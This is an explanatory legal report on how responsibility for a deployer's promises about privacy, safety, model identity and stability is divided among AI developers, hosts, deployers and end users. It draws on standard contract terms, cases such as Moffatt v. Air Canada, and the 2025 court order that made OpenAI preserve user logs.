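# Who answers for a company's promises about the AI model it builds on

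## How a promise about an AI model reaches the end user

An AI model is software that a company trains on large amounts of data until it can, for instance, answer questions in plain language. Training a capable model takes so much data and computing power that most firms selling AI products instead pay to use another company's model and build their product around it. They then tell their own customers that the product keeps conversations private, for example, or that it is safe, runs on a certain well-known model, or will keep working as it does today. Often only the company that trained the model, or the company whose computers run it, can make such a statement true, and the user has usually never dealt with either. If the statement proves false, who has to answer for it depends on contracts, consumer and privacy law, and increasingly on laws written for AI.

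### The companies in the chain

A hypothetical ten-person firm sells a customer-service assistant to online shops. When a shopper types a question about a late parcel into the chat window on a shop's website, the assistant replies. The firm did not train the model that writes the replies, but it wrote the standing instructions the model receives with every question, connected the model to the shop's order records, designed the chat window, and published a web page describing the product.

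The model developer is the company that trained the model and sets the terms on which others may use it. Sometimes the developer runs the model on its own machines, and sometimes a host does. A host is a cloud platform that runs another company's model and sells access to it. A firm may also buy access from a reseller, which passes requests to someone else's model and charges for the service, with or without the developer's permission. The small firm is the deployer because it offers users a product built on someone else's model. The shop pays the firm and makes its own promises to shoppers, who are the end users. "Upstream" means towards the developer and "downstream" means towards the end user.

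This arrangement is ordinary. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, used nearly the same example in a January 2024 blog post, in which a company trains a language model and sells access to stores, hotels and banks for their customer-service chatbots. Neumann and Singh's *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* also opens with a customer-service chatbot, divided among a company that provides the model, another that hosts it, a developer who adds guardrails and specific knowledge, and the user. Neumann and Singh observe that each company can generally see and control only the parts it manages. The small firm sends out a question and gets text back, but it can't see what happens in between.

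### Four kinds of promise

The firm promises shops on its web page that nobody will train AI on their customers' messages. The firm controls its own logs, but once a message leaves its server, the host and the developer decide whether to store it and how to use it. They have a reason to want it. Brown (2023) noted that large sellers of AI services commonly asked customers for permission to use submitted data to improve their products (*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body). The firm can refuse permission, but it cannot inspect the developer's training data to check whether the developer complied. So the developer makes the promise first, the firm repeats it to the shop, and the shop repeats it to the shopper. An exception in the developer's terms can be left out as the promise is repeated.

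Responsibility for safety is harder to assign, since no one company controls it. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. A host may add filters, or compress the model so that it costs less to run. The deployer's instructions can make the model's behaviour stricter or looser. Neumann and Singh give a hypothetical case of a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes of feeling overwhelmed, and a database supplies recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis. A model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. This could happen without any component failing. A company that had tested only its own component would have found nothing wrong, but the company whose name is on the chat window had told users the product was safe.

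The firm also advertises the name of the model it chose, and shops may pay more for an assistant that runs on a famous one. But the host or reseller controls which model receives the question. The reply is ordinary text with no reliable mark of where it came from, so a firm that buys access through a reseller may be repeating a claim it cannot easily check.

The last issue is behaviour over time. The firm demonstrates the assistant in March and sells it on the understanding that it will answer the same way in September. The firm can rewrite its own instructions when answers go wrong, but the developer can update the underlying model or withdraw it. Brown cites a 2022 proposal by Stanford researchers that the industry adopt a norm under which a developer who does either notifies everyone downstream. But Brown points out that where people can download a model without telling its developer,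 the developer may not know whom to notify.

### The legal routes

Someone who has relied on one of these promises has six main routes to an answer, and they reach different companies.

Under contract law, a party that breaks a term owes the other party a remedy, usually money. The shop can sue the firm, and the firm can sue its supplier, but the shopper ordinarily has no contract with the developer. Warranties, indemnities and caps on liability determine how much a successful claim is worth.

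A misrepresentation claim is based on a representation, which is a statement of fact on which another party relies. To prove negligent misrepresentation, the person misled must show that the speaker owed them a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the speaker made it carelessly, and that reasonable reliance on it caused a loss.

Under consumer-deception law, a public authority can act against a business that misleads consumers, even if no consumer sues. In the United States, the FTC pursues false claims, unsupported claims, and omissions of facts that would have mattered to buyers. If a company sells access to AI models, the FTC holds it to its commitments wherever it made them, including in advertising and online marketplaces.

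Under data-protection law, a company's duties depend on whether it is a controller, which decides how and why to process personal data, or a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf and instructions. The label in a contract does not settle which role a company has. Brown notes that an AI supplier whose terms describe it as a processor may in reality be a controller if it uses customers' data to improve its own products.

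*Product liability.* Under strict liability, the producer of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, even without proof of carelessness. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is a group of lawyers that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology. It thinks Britain's strict regime is likely to apply mainly where AI is inside a physical product, Freshfields reports in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The regime could cover a talking toy, but probably not the shop's chat window.

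An *AI-specific statute* gives a company duties because of its role in making or using AI, regardless of what it has promised. The leading example is the EU's AI Act, whose roles differ somewhat from the ones above.

### Who should answer

Lawyers, regulators and companies disagree about who in the chain should be responsible. The case for holding the deployer responsible is that it chose its words and knows how people use the product. Courts and regulators have so far found this persuasive, at least when a customer complains.

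The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The answer linked to a page on the same site that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and nobody argued that a supplier was to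 blame. The decision therefore establishes that the airline was liable to the customer, but leaves open whether it could have recovered the money from someone else.

The FTC has acted against a company over its claims about a model that others built. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had not created, trained or adjusted the model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, while Workado told buyers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia. The students had published their test results. On a mix of human and AI writing from outside academia, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado settled, and in August 2025 the FTC approved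 an order forbidding it from making claims about how well such products work without competent and reliable evidence. The case for holding the deployer responsible is especially strong here because Workado could have read the facts online. It would be harder to make against a firm whose supplier withheld them.

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), tells businesses that they answer for an AI agent as they would for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. They should also check that the supplier has trained it properly. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) reads negligence law in a similar way. According to SCL's summary, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), careless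 users of AI are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while developers of general-purpose models will generally be less exposed when the harm comes from a use they could not foresee or that someone downstream tested badly. The Ada Lovelace Institute is more critical of English law, concluding that businesses and individuals have "no meaningful protection" against harms from AI assistants, as MLex reports in *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*.

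The opposing case is that the developer has most of the information about the model and most of the control over it. NTIA, a US government agency, collected public comments on the question, and its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) records the argument that developers have privileged knowledge and may be best placed to manage certain risks. Brown makes the point most clearly for a deployer like the small firm, which only sends queries to a model and receives answers. In that situation the developer alone controls the model's data and design, so only the developer can correct the model. Brown also cites a 2022 open letter in which European civil-society groups warned that moving every legal duty to downstream companies would make AI less safe, because those companies lack the skills and access to fix anything. The groups added that a flaw in one model can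 spread to several hundred products. They still wanted deployers to handle human oversight and testing for the particular use.

Sometimes, though, the company building on a model also controls how it behaves. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that a company that modifies a model can make it more capable or remove its safety features, and that rules aimed only at the original developer can then fail.

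In *MacPherson v. Buick*, which Brown discusses, New York's highest court held in 1916 that a carmaker could not sell a car without simple tests of its component parts. The manufacturer knew how the car was made, while the buyer and the local dealer had no real insight into it. The small firm resembles Buick in some ways and the dealer in others, so the choice of comparison matters. It assembles a product from parts and can test the result, as Buick could, but it cannot open up the model, just as a dealer could not supervise the factory. For a claim about what the assistant tells shoppers about refunds, the comparison with Buick seems right, because the firm can try a few hundred refund questions before it sells anything. The dealer seems the closer comparison for a claim about whether the developer has kept a copy of those questions, because no amount of testing will reveal that.

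### Two proposals

In June 2023, Brown argued that regulators should require companies to pass critical information both up and down the supply chain. This would include documents on how a developer trained and tested its model, notice of changes, and a channel for deployers to report faults and request remedies. He reasoned that deployers need information from upstream to meet their own legal duties, and that when they notice a fault, often only the supplier can fix it. Small companies cannot count on negotiating for any of this, he argued, because their suppliers are larger and may not offer custom contracts. He also argued that without outside pressure, people tend to leave the problem to others, citing interviews with 27 AI practitioners who consistently acknowledged harms but saw them as someone else's responsibility.

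He acknowledged that people can fail to act on the information they receive, so regulators would also need penalties and incentives. He also acknowledged that a British regulator may struggle to enforce anything against a developer abroad.

BSA, a trade association for software companies, argues instead in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (June 2026) that a company's duties should fit its role. BSA says that companies could then carry out their duties with the information they have, that customers would be better protected because the company best placed to spot a risk would have to deal with it, and that the rules would be workable. BSA would call the small firm an "integrator" and the shop a "deployer". In its account, a developer knows how it built the model but generally not how others use it. An integrator knows what it changed but usually has no direct insight into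 the model's original development or later use. A deployer knows the particular use and often has the direct relationship with consumers. BSA cites the split between controllers and processors in privacy law as proof that legislators can write rules this way.

Both proposals tie responsibility to knowledge and control. BSA bases each company's duties on what it knows now, whereas Brown wants the law to change who knows what. BSA has a fair point that a ten-person firm should not have to certify training it never saw. But the firm can still make claims about that training in its advertising, and assigning duties by role does little about that. If the firm's web page promises that nobody trains on shoppers' messages, consumer law will hold the firm to that promise whatever its role. Brown's proposal is more useful for this kind of promise because it would at least give the firm something to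 check its claims against.

Meanwhile the firm has to rely on its contracts. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) notes that a model developer may seek to exclude liability for what a customer does with the model and make the deployer responsible for testing. A&O Shearman, in *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, describes companies that build applications on such models as a "squeezed middle" because they may owe their customers more than they can recover from their suppliers. If the small firm owes a shop £50,000 over a broken promise about data, and the developer's terms limit its liability to £5,000, the firm pays the other £45,000 itself, even if the developer kept the messages.

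## What the standard contracts promise and disclaim

A small deployer rarely negotiates with the company that makes its model. It clicks "I agree" to the developer's standard terms, which determine what it can claim if the developer fails it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish such terms for business customers, separately from the terms for users of their chat apps.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on 17 June 2025 and were still in force in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's current Services Agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026). An earlier edition, which OpenAI users discussed in *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), took effect on 31 May 2025. The six clauses that ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) quotes from the current edition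 match the May 2025 wording. But *OpenAI Business Terms* also reports that five sentences changed on 13 June 2026 and that OpenAI left the January date on the document, so a firm that may need to prove what it agreed to should save a copy. Google's terms for the Gemini API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model) are dated 23 March 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*.

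### The promise not to train

All three developers promise to limit how they use paying customers' content. Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content", which covers what the customer and its users send and what the model returns. In the May 2025 edition, OpenAI promises that it "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. This promise is wider because it also rules out uses that don't train a model, such as an engineer reading conversations to improve a filter. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) similarly bar Google from using prompts or responses from paid use to improve its products.

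None of the standard contracts promises that nobody will store or read the messages. OpenAI may still use content to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. A small firm selling a customer-service assistant can therefore tell shops that the model's developer has agreed not to train on their messages, but its contract doesn't support a claim that nobody keeps them.

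The training promise also has exceptions that a firm could trigger without noticing. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let a customer switch on Development Partner Mode, which allows Anthropic to train on the data the customer submits. Under the 2024 edition of Google's terms, Google could use prompts from the free service to develop its products, and human reviewers could read them. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK got the paid service's data terms even on the free service. ConductAtlas reports that the current edition still separates paid from unpaid use. If one of the firm's engineers tests a new feature on the free service with real messages from shoppers, the firm may have broken its own promise even though the model's developer did nothing wrong.

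Another exception affects customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer does not store prompts and outputs after it returns the response. Anthropic can designate certain models as "Covered Models" and may keep their inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even if it has agreed to zero data retention with the customer. This exception also applies on cloud platforms. When Amazon or Google hosts Claude, Anthropic's model, the technology Anthropic supplies ordinarily gives it no access to the customer's inputs and outputs, but with a Covered Model, Anthropic processes that data on the customer's behalf. A firm that has told shops "our model provider stores nothing" would have to withdraw that statement before switching to a Covered Model.

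### Statements and warranties

The remedy for a failed promise depends on the kind of promise. A party that relied on a false representation, for instance in deciding to sign a contract, may be able to undo the contract or claim damages. A warranty is a promise within the contract that something is or will be true. If it proves untrue, the party that received the warranty can claim damages, usually without having to show that anyone was careless.

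Damages for negligent misrepresentation and breach of warranty can differ. Suppose a shop pays $1,200 for an assistant because the firm says messages stay private. An assistant with that privacy would be worth $1,500 to the shop, but the one it received is worth $700. Damages for negligent misrepresentation generally aim to put the shop back where it was before it relied on the statement, so it gets the $500 it overpaid. Damages for breach of warranty aim to put it where it would be if the statement had been true, so it gets the $800 difference in value.

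The developers warrant very little. Anthropic warrants only that it has authority to enter into the contract and that doing so will not break its own corporate rules. It provides everything else "as is", and expressly disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate or that the service will run without interruption. OpenAI went further in May 2025, warranting that its services would conform "in all material respects with the Documentation", which it defined to include its public documentation. If that documentation describes how long OpenAI stores a request, a customer could argue that the warranty covers the description. That reading seems reasonable, though OpenAI could reply that the warranty is about how the software works.

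The promise not to train still applies despite the "as is" clauses, because both companies exclude from the disclaimer whatever they have expressly promised in the agreement. But the clauses make it hard to rely on anything outside the agreement, and both companies' contracts also say the written terms are the whole agreement. The firm would therefore struggle to enforce a reassuring blog post or a salesperson's email as a contractual promise.

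### Who answers for a wrong answer

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all make the customer responsible for how it uses the model's outputs. The May 2025 edition of OpenAI's contract makes the customer "solely responsible" for using outputs and for evaluating their accuracy. Google made customers responsible for their own use of generated content and for its use by anyone they share it with. Anthropic also requires the customer to tell its users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them independently.

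*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a company's duty to its customers, after the airline's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, which meant taking reasonable care that its statements were accurate. The airline had not shown that it took such care with the chatbot.

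Reliance was the harder issue, because Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read the correct rule on the page the chatbot linked to. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. It also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. It rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

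The tribunal set the damages at the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Air Canada referred to its tariff, which contains its contract terms, but did not give the tribunal the relevant part. So the tribunal never decided whether a well-drafted exclusion would have protected the airline.

The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but it applied ordinary negligence law, so other courts will probably treat a chatbot's answers as statements by the company that puts it on its website. If the airline had bought the model on terms like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, it would probably have recovered nothing from its supplier, because those terms make the customer responsible for checking the answers.

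Anthropic's required warning might have helped the airline by making Moffatt's reliance look less reasonable. Similar warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (May 2025), a defamation case in Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely said that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because it had warned users about errors and partly because the journalist who received the answer had quickly established that it was untrue. Moffatt, by contrast, was a customer who asked a seller about its own prices and believed the answer. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" would be a weak defence for a shop whose assistant exists to explain its refund policy.

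### Why the shopper usually cannot sue the developer

The shopper whose messages a developer misused also has no contract with the developer, and under the doctrine of privity, only the parties to a contract can ordinarily enforce it.

The main exception is third-party beneficiary rules, which let an outsider enforce a contract made for their benefit. OpenAI ruled this out in May 2025, stating that its agreement has no intended third-party beneficiaries and gives no third party a right to sue. Anthropic's contract has no such clause, but a shopper would still need a right to sue under the general law. Both companies choose Irish law for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and Californian law for everyone else. Ireland has no general statute letting third parties enforce contracts, although England has had one since 1999.

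California does allow such claims, but its Supreme Court read the exception narrowly in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). An employee sued her employer's payroll company, saying it had miscalculated her wages. The court held that a third party must show, among other things, that benefiting the third party was a motivating purpose of the contract. It reasoned that employers hire payroll companies for their own benefit, so the employee could not enforce the contract. It also rejected her claims for negligence and negligent misrepresentation. A shopper suing a model developer is in much the same position, since the firm bought access to the model to run its own business.

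Physical injury can give someone a claim without a contract. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a federal court in Florida let a mother proceed with claims against both the chatbot company and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI's chatbots. The court allowed the claims against Google partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the theory never reached a trial. Product liability mainly covers injury and property damage, so the theory would be much less useful to a shopper complaining that a developer trained on a message about a late parcel.

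### Limits on disclaimers

The small firm has some freedom to copy the developers and sell its assistant "as is" to shops, which are businesses, but less with consumers. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company that sells digital content to consumers cannot exclude the requirements that the content be of satisfactory quality and match its description. A business also cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Across the EU, unfair standard terms do not bind consumers. American law is more permissive, since most states let a seller disclaim implied warranties if it does so conspicuously. But a disclaimer does not stop the FTC from acting against a deceptive advertisement.

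A deployer selling to consumers therefore cannot pass on every exclusion that it accepted from its developer.

### The copyright indemnity

The developers are more generous about copyright. They offer indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from specified claims. Anthropic will defend a paying customer, and pay any judgment, if someone alleges that authorised use of the service or its outputs infringes intellectual property. This includes claims about the data used to train the model. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover claims that an API customer's use or distribution of outputs infringes someone's rights. Google Cloud describes two indemnities, one for its use of training data and one for generated output.

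The exclusions matter most to companies that build products. OpenAI's output indemnity does not apply where the customer or its users:

- knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe
- disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant citation, filtering or safety features
- lacked the right to use the input or fine-tuning files that produced the output

OpenAI's indemnity also does not apply to certain trademark claims, to content from a third party's offering, or to output that someone has modified or "used in combination with products or services" from elsewhere. The small firm's entire product combines OpenAI's output with the firm's own software and a shop's records. If the assistant reproduces a paragraph from a rival shop's copyrighted size guide, OpenAI could say that the indemnity does not apply. Read literally, the exclusion would leave almost any deployer without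 cover, so a court might hesitate to read it that way. Anthropic also excludes combinations, but only "to the extent" that the claim arises from them. This is better for the firm, because if the copied paragraph came straight from the model, the combination did not cause the claim.

Buying through a host can change who gives the indemnity. The foundation models on Google Cloud's list of indemnified services are all Google's own, so a firm that uses Claude through Google has to seek cover from Anthropic. Under its service terms, Anthropic is "not responsible" for the cloud platform. Microsoft has separate terms for Claude inside its own products. An older version of Google's clause, collected in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, covered only services the customer had paid for, not use under credits or a free tier.

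Experimental features are even riskier. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an indemnity for beta services, and Anthropic limits its liability for them to $1,000 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

None of these indemnities protects the customer when the developer breaks a promise about data. The customer's own indemnity to the developer might even require the customer to cover the developer's losses. OpenAI's May 2025 edition requires the customer to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to the customer's application or content. If a shopper sued OpenAI for mishandling a message typed into the customer's chat window, OpenAI could argue that the claim relates to the customer's content and that the customer must pay. Courts tend to read indemnities narrowly when the party seeking payment is itself at fault, but OpenAI's wording contains no exception for such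 cases. Anthropic also requires customers to indemnify it against claims about their inputs, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the agreement or violation of law.

### Changing the service and naming the supplier

The firm may sell shops a year's subscription, but its suppliers commit to much shorter periods. Anthropic can end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, and its updated terms normally take effect 30 days after it posts them. It can also suspend access, without liability, if providing the service would break the law or if one of its own vendors cuts it off. OpenAI must notify a customer of an update that materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave and must still give 30 days' notice, a rule that ConductAtlas also found in the current edition. The firm could easily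 need all five days to check whether its assistant still works.

Google Cloud (2026) lists 11 dates between January and July 2026 on which it changed the terms for particular services, although many of the changes were minor. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* also notes a longer commitment of 12 months' notice for API changes that are incompatible with existing software. This protects the connection between the firm's software and the model, but it is less clear whether it protects the quality of the answers.

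The contracts also affect what the firm can say about its supplier. Under the May 2025 edition of OpenAI's agreement, neither party may use the other's name or logo in marketing, or make any public statement about their relationship, without written permission each time. So the firm would need permission to advertise truthfully that its assistant runs on an OpenAI model. Anthropic's terms let it name the firm as a customer unless the firm opts out, but don't give the firm a matching right. Anthropic publishes separate guidelines on how customers may use its trademarks and logos. A developer has good reason to stop strangers from implying that it endorses their products, but these restrictions may make it harder for buyers to learn whose model they are using, and so whose promises they depend on.

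### How much the firm can recover

A liability cap is the most that one party can owe the other under a contract. Anthropic caps its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's current cap and Google Cloud's cap are also 12 months of fees. Google bases its liability limit for the Gemini API on what the customer paid to use it, as a ConductAtlas extract shows.

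Anthropic exempts only the indemnities from its cap, while OpenAI's May 2025 edition also exempted gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The difference matters if a developer deliberately trains on messages it promised not to use. Anthropic's customers might still escape the cap under Californian law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (April 2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. But the court allowed parties to limit damages for breach of contract alone, so the customer would have to show that the developer had also violated a legal duty independent of the contract. The cap would probably still apply if an engineer had merely misconfigured a database.

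Suppose the small firm pays its model developer $60,000 a year under a contract that caps the developer's liability at 12 months' fees. The firm has promised 200 shops, with no limit on its own liability, that nobody will train AI on their customers' messages. The developer then accidentally trains on them. Each shop proves a loss of $10,000, perhaps because it had made a similar promise to its own customers and had to compensate them.

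The firm owes the 200 shops $10,000 each, or $2 million in total. It can recover at most $60,000 from the developer, or $300 per shop, and must pay the remaining $1.94 million itself. A ten-person company would probably become insolvent, and then the shops would bear most of the loss.

Even the $60,000 is optimistic, because Anthropic excludes indirect and consequential losses and could argue that the firm's payments to shops fall into that category. If that argument succeeded, the firm would recover nothing. OpenAI's May 2025 edition was better for customers on this point because it lifted the exclusion for breaches of confidentiality and treated customers' content as confidential, though the cap still applied. The firm would also have to arbitrate its claim individually, because both developers rule out class actions. If it had been a customer for only three months, the cap would be the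 $15,000 it had paid.

Better drafting could narrow the gap. The developer could agree to a higher cap for data breaches, such as five times the annual fees. Or the firm could limit its liability to each shop to 12 months of that shop's subscription, which is $1,200.

| Drafting | Firm owes shops | Most it can recover | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard cap upstream, no cap downstream | $2,000,000 | $60,000 | $1,940,000 |
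| Cap of five times fees upstream | $2,000,000 | $300,000 | $1,700,000 |
| Cap of one year's subscription downstream | $240,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Both of these caps | $240,000 | $240,000 | $0 |
| Uncapped upstream indemnity for data claims | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $0 |

An uncapped indemnity for claims arising from the developer's own misuse of data would be the simplest solution for everyone except the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic already leave their copyright indemnities uncapped, so the developer would only have to do the same for these claims. A ten-person firm is unlikely to get this term, but a large bank might. The US government has drafted a clause that would apply some of its own requirements to contractors' AI suppliers.

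The firm can adopt the downstream cap, but this closes the gap mostly by moving the loss to the shops. Each shop would receive at most $1,200 for a $10,000 loss. A court might also refuse to enforce the cap if the customers were consumers.

The easiest change would be to reword the promise. The firm currently guarantees what the developer will do. It could instead tell shops that the developer has agreed by contract not to train on their customers' messages, and that the firm has left the data-sharing setting off. The firm can check both statements before publishing them, and both stay true even if the developer later breaks the contract.

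## The 2025 court order that stopped OpenAI deleting data

Early in 2025 the small firm could have told shops that its model provider, OpenAI, deletes their customers' messages within 30 days. OpenAI's published API policy supported this, except where the law required OpenAI to keep the data. On 13 May a New York judge ordered OpenAI to stop deleting data, in a copyright suit that did not involve the firm. If the firm had left out the exception, its statement to shops was now false.

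### Why the publishers wanted the logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In April 2025 the federal courts combined a dozen similar cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The main issue is whether OpenAI could lawfully train on the plaintiffs' work. The news publishers also say that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for users. The best evidence of that would be OpenAI's output logs, which contain users' prompts and the model's replies.

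In January 2025 the publishers asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, to make OpenAI keep all its logs. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. She also asked what law stopped it from doing so, "as opposed to why you would not". When the publishers asked again in May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would keep the data without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

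Wang's second *Order* (2025), three days later, explained more of her reasoning with a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete all their chats. Both sides expected to study a sample, because OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations. If people who copied articles delete their chats more often than other users, a sample of the surviving chats will understate the copying. For example, if 1,000 chats in a million reproduce an article, and users delete half of those but only a tenth of the rest, about 0.056% of the surviving chats reproduce an article, compared with 0.1% of the original million.

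OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider her order in a letter of 14 May, then filed an objection with Judge Stein on 3 June (OpenAI, 2025). It said the publishers had no evidence that anyone deleted chats to hide what they had done, and had implicitly admitted that at least 99.994% of the data would be irrelevant to their claims. It argued that keeping all the data would take months of engineering and expose what people had written about their health, families and businesses. OpenAI also said Wang had relied on a false accusation, made the day before her order, that it had deleted data in response to the lawsuit.

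The complaint about missing evidence is weaker than it looks, because the deleted chats are the best evidence of what people delete. That justifies keeping some of them long enough to check. It is a weaker reason to keep everyone's indefinitely, and OpenAI had proposed a way to compare deleted chats with retained ones. Wang endorsed the comparison at a hearing on 27 May but left her order in force while the parties worked on it. Stein rejected OpenAI's objection on 26 June, saying it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

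### Which products the order covered

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, explained the scope of the order to customers on 5 June. The table follows *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025).

| Product | OpenAI's usual practice | Under the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Removes deleted chats within 30 days, with legal and security exceptions | Kept them |
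| ChatGPT Team | Removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless legally required to keep them | Kept them |
| API | Removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, unless legally required to keep them | Kept them |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless legally required to keep them | Not affected |
| API with zero data retention | Never logs inputs or outputs | Nothing to keep |

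Enterprise customers had no stronger promise than API customers, but Wang said at the May hearing that her order did not cover them.

OpenAI argued that the API should be exempt too. Every API request follows the same 30-day deletion schedule, so customers could not cover their tracks by choosing which requests to delete. That seems right, but the schedule also meant that OpenAI would normally have no old API logs to sample. Deletion would therefore remove nearly all the API evidence, while it might bias the ChatGPT evidence.

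OpenAI also told Stein that API customers, such as legal research services, "rely on OpenAI's data retention policies when interfacing with their own customers". The small firm relies on them in the same way. OpenAI called its commitments to API customers "ironclad", and in a footnote quoted the exception for data it was legally required to keep.

### How the duty ended and what became of the logs

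The parties eventually negotiated the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, which released OpenAI from saving new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from user requests originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

OpenAI also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, wherever the requests came from. Most of the domains look like small news sites, which suggests that the publishers suspected those sites of using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles. A deployer whose account was linked to a listed domain still could not promise deletion within 30 days.

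On 22 October, OpenAI updated Lightcap's page to say that it was storing "limited historical April–September 2025 user data", which only a small legal and security team could open. The range presumably starts in April because data due for deletion when the order arrived could be up to 30 days old. OpenAI said it would not give the data to the Times or the court "at this time", and it appears to have made no public statement on the matter since. The stipulation sets no date for deletion, and Stein has yet to decide whether the training was fair use, so messages that OpenAI should have deleted in the summer of 2025 may still be on its servers.

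The publishers did obtain other logs. They asked for 120 million chats but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with personal details removed, while reserving the right to seek more (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). Those chats date from December 2022 to November 2024 and include none from API or business customers (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025)). In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats, from before it installed a filter against reproducing copyrighted text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Neither set seems to come from the data OpenAI stored under the 2025 order.

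The parties also dispute whether OpenAI obeyed the order. OpenAI told Stein in June 2025 that it had begun saving text from consumer ChatGPT and the API. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that it kept deleting consumer chats after the order, including more than a million they had selected for the 20 million sample. They also allege that it "destroyed virtually all of its API logs", though much of that could be routine deletion from before the order. They quote Wang as saying in February 2026 that there was "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026)) and in August accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026)). The motion still appears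 to be pending.

If OpenAI disobeyed the order and kept deleting API logs, the small firm's promise to shops stayed true, but the firm has no way of finding out whether it did.

### Who broke the promise

OpenAI almost certainly did not break its contract with the firm. It had said it would delete API data after 30 days unless the law required it to keep the data, and a court then ordered it to do so. The firm therefore has no claim against OpenAI, and the liability cap does not apply.

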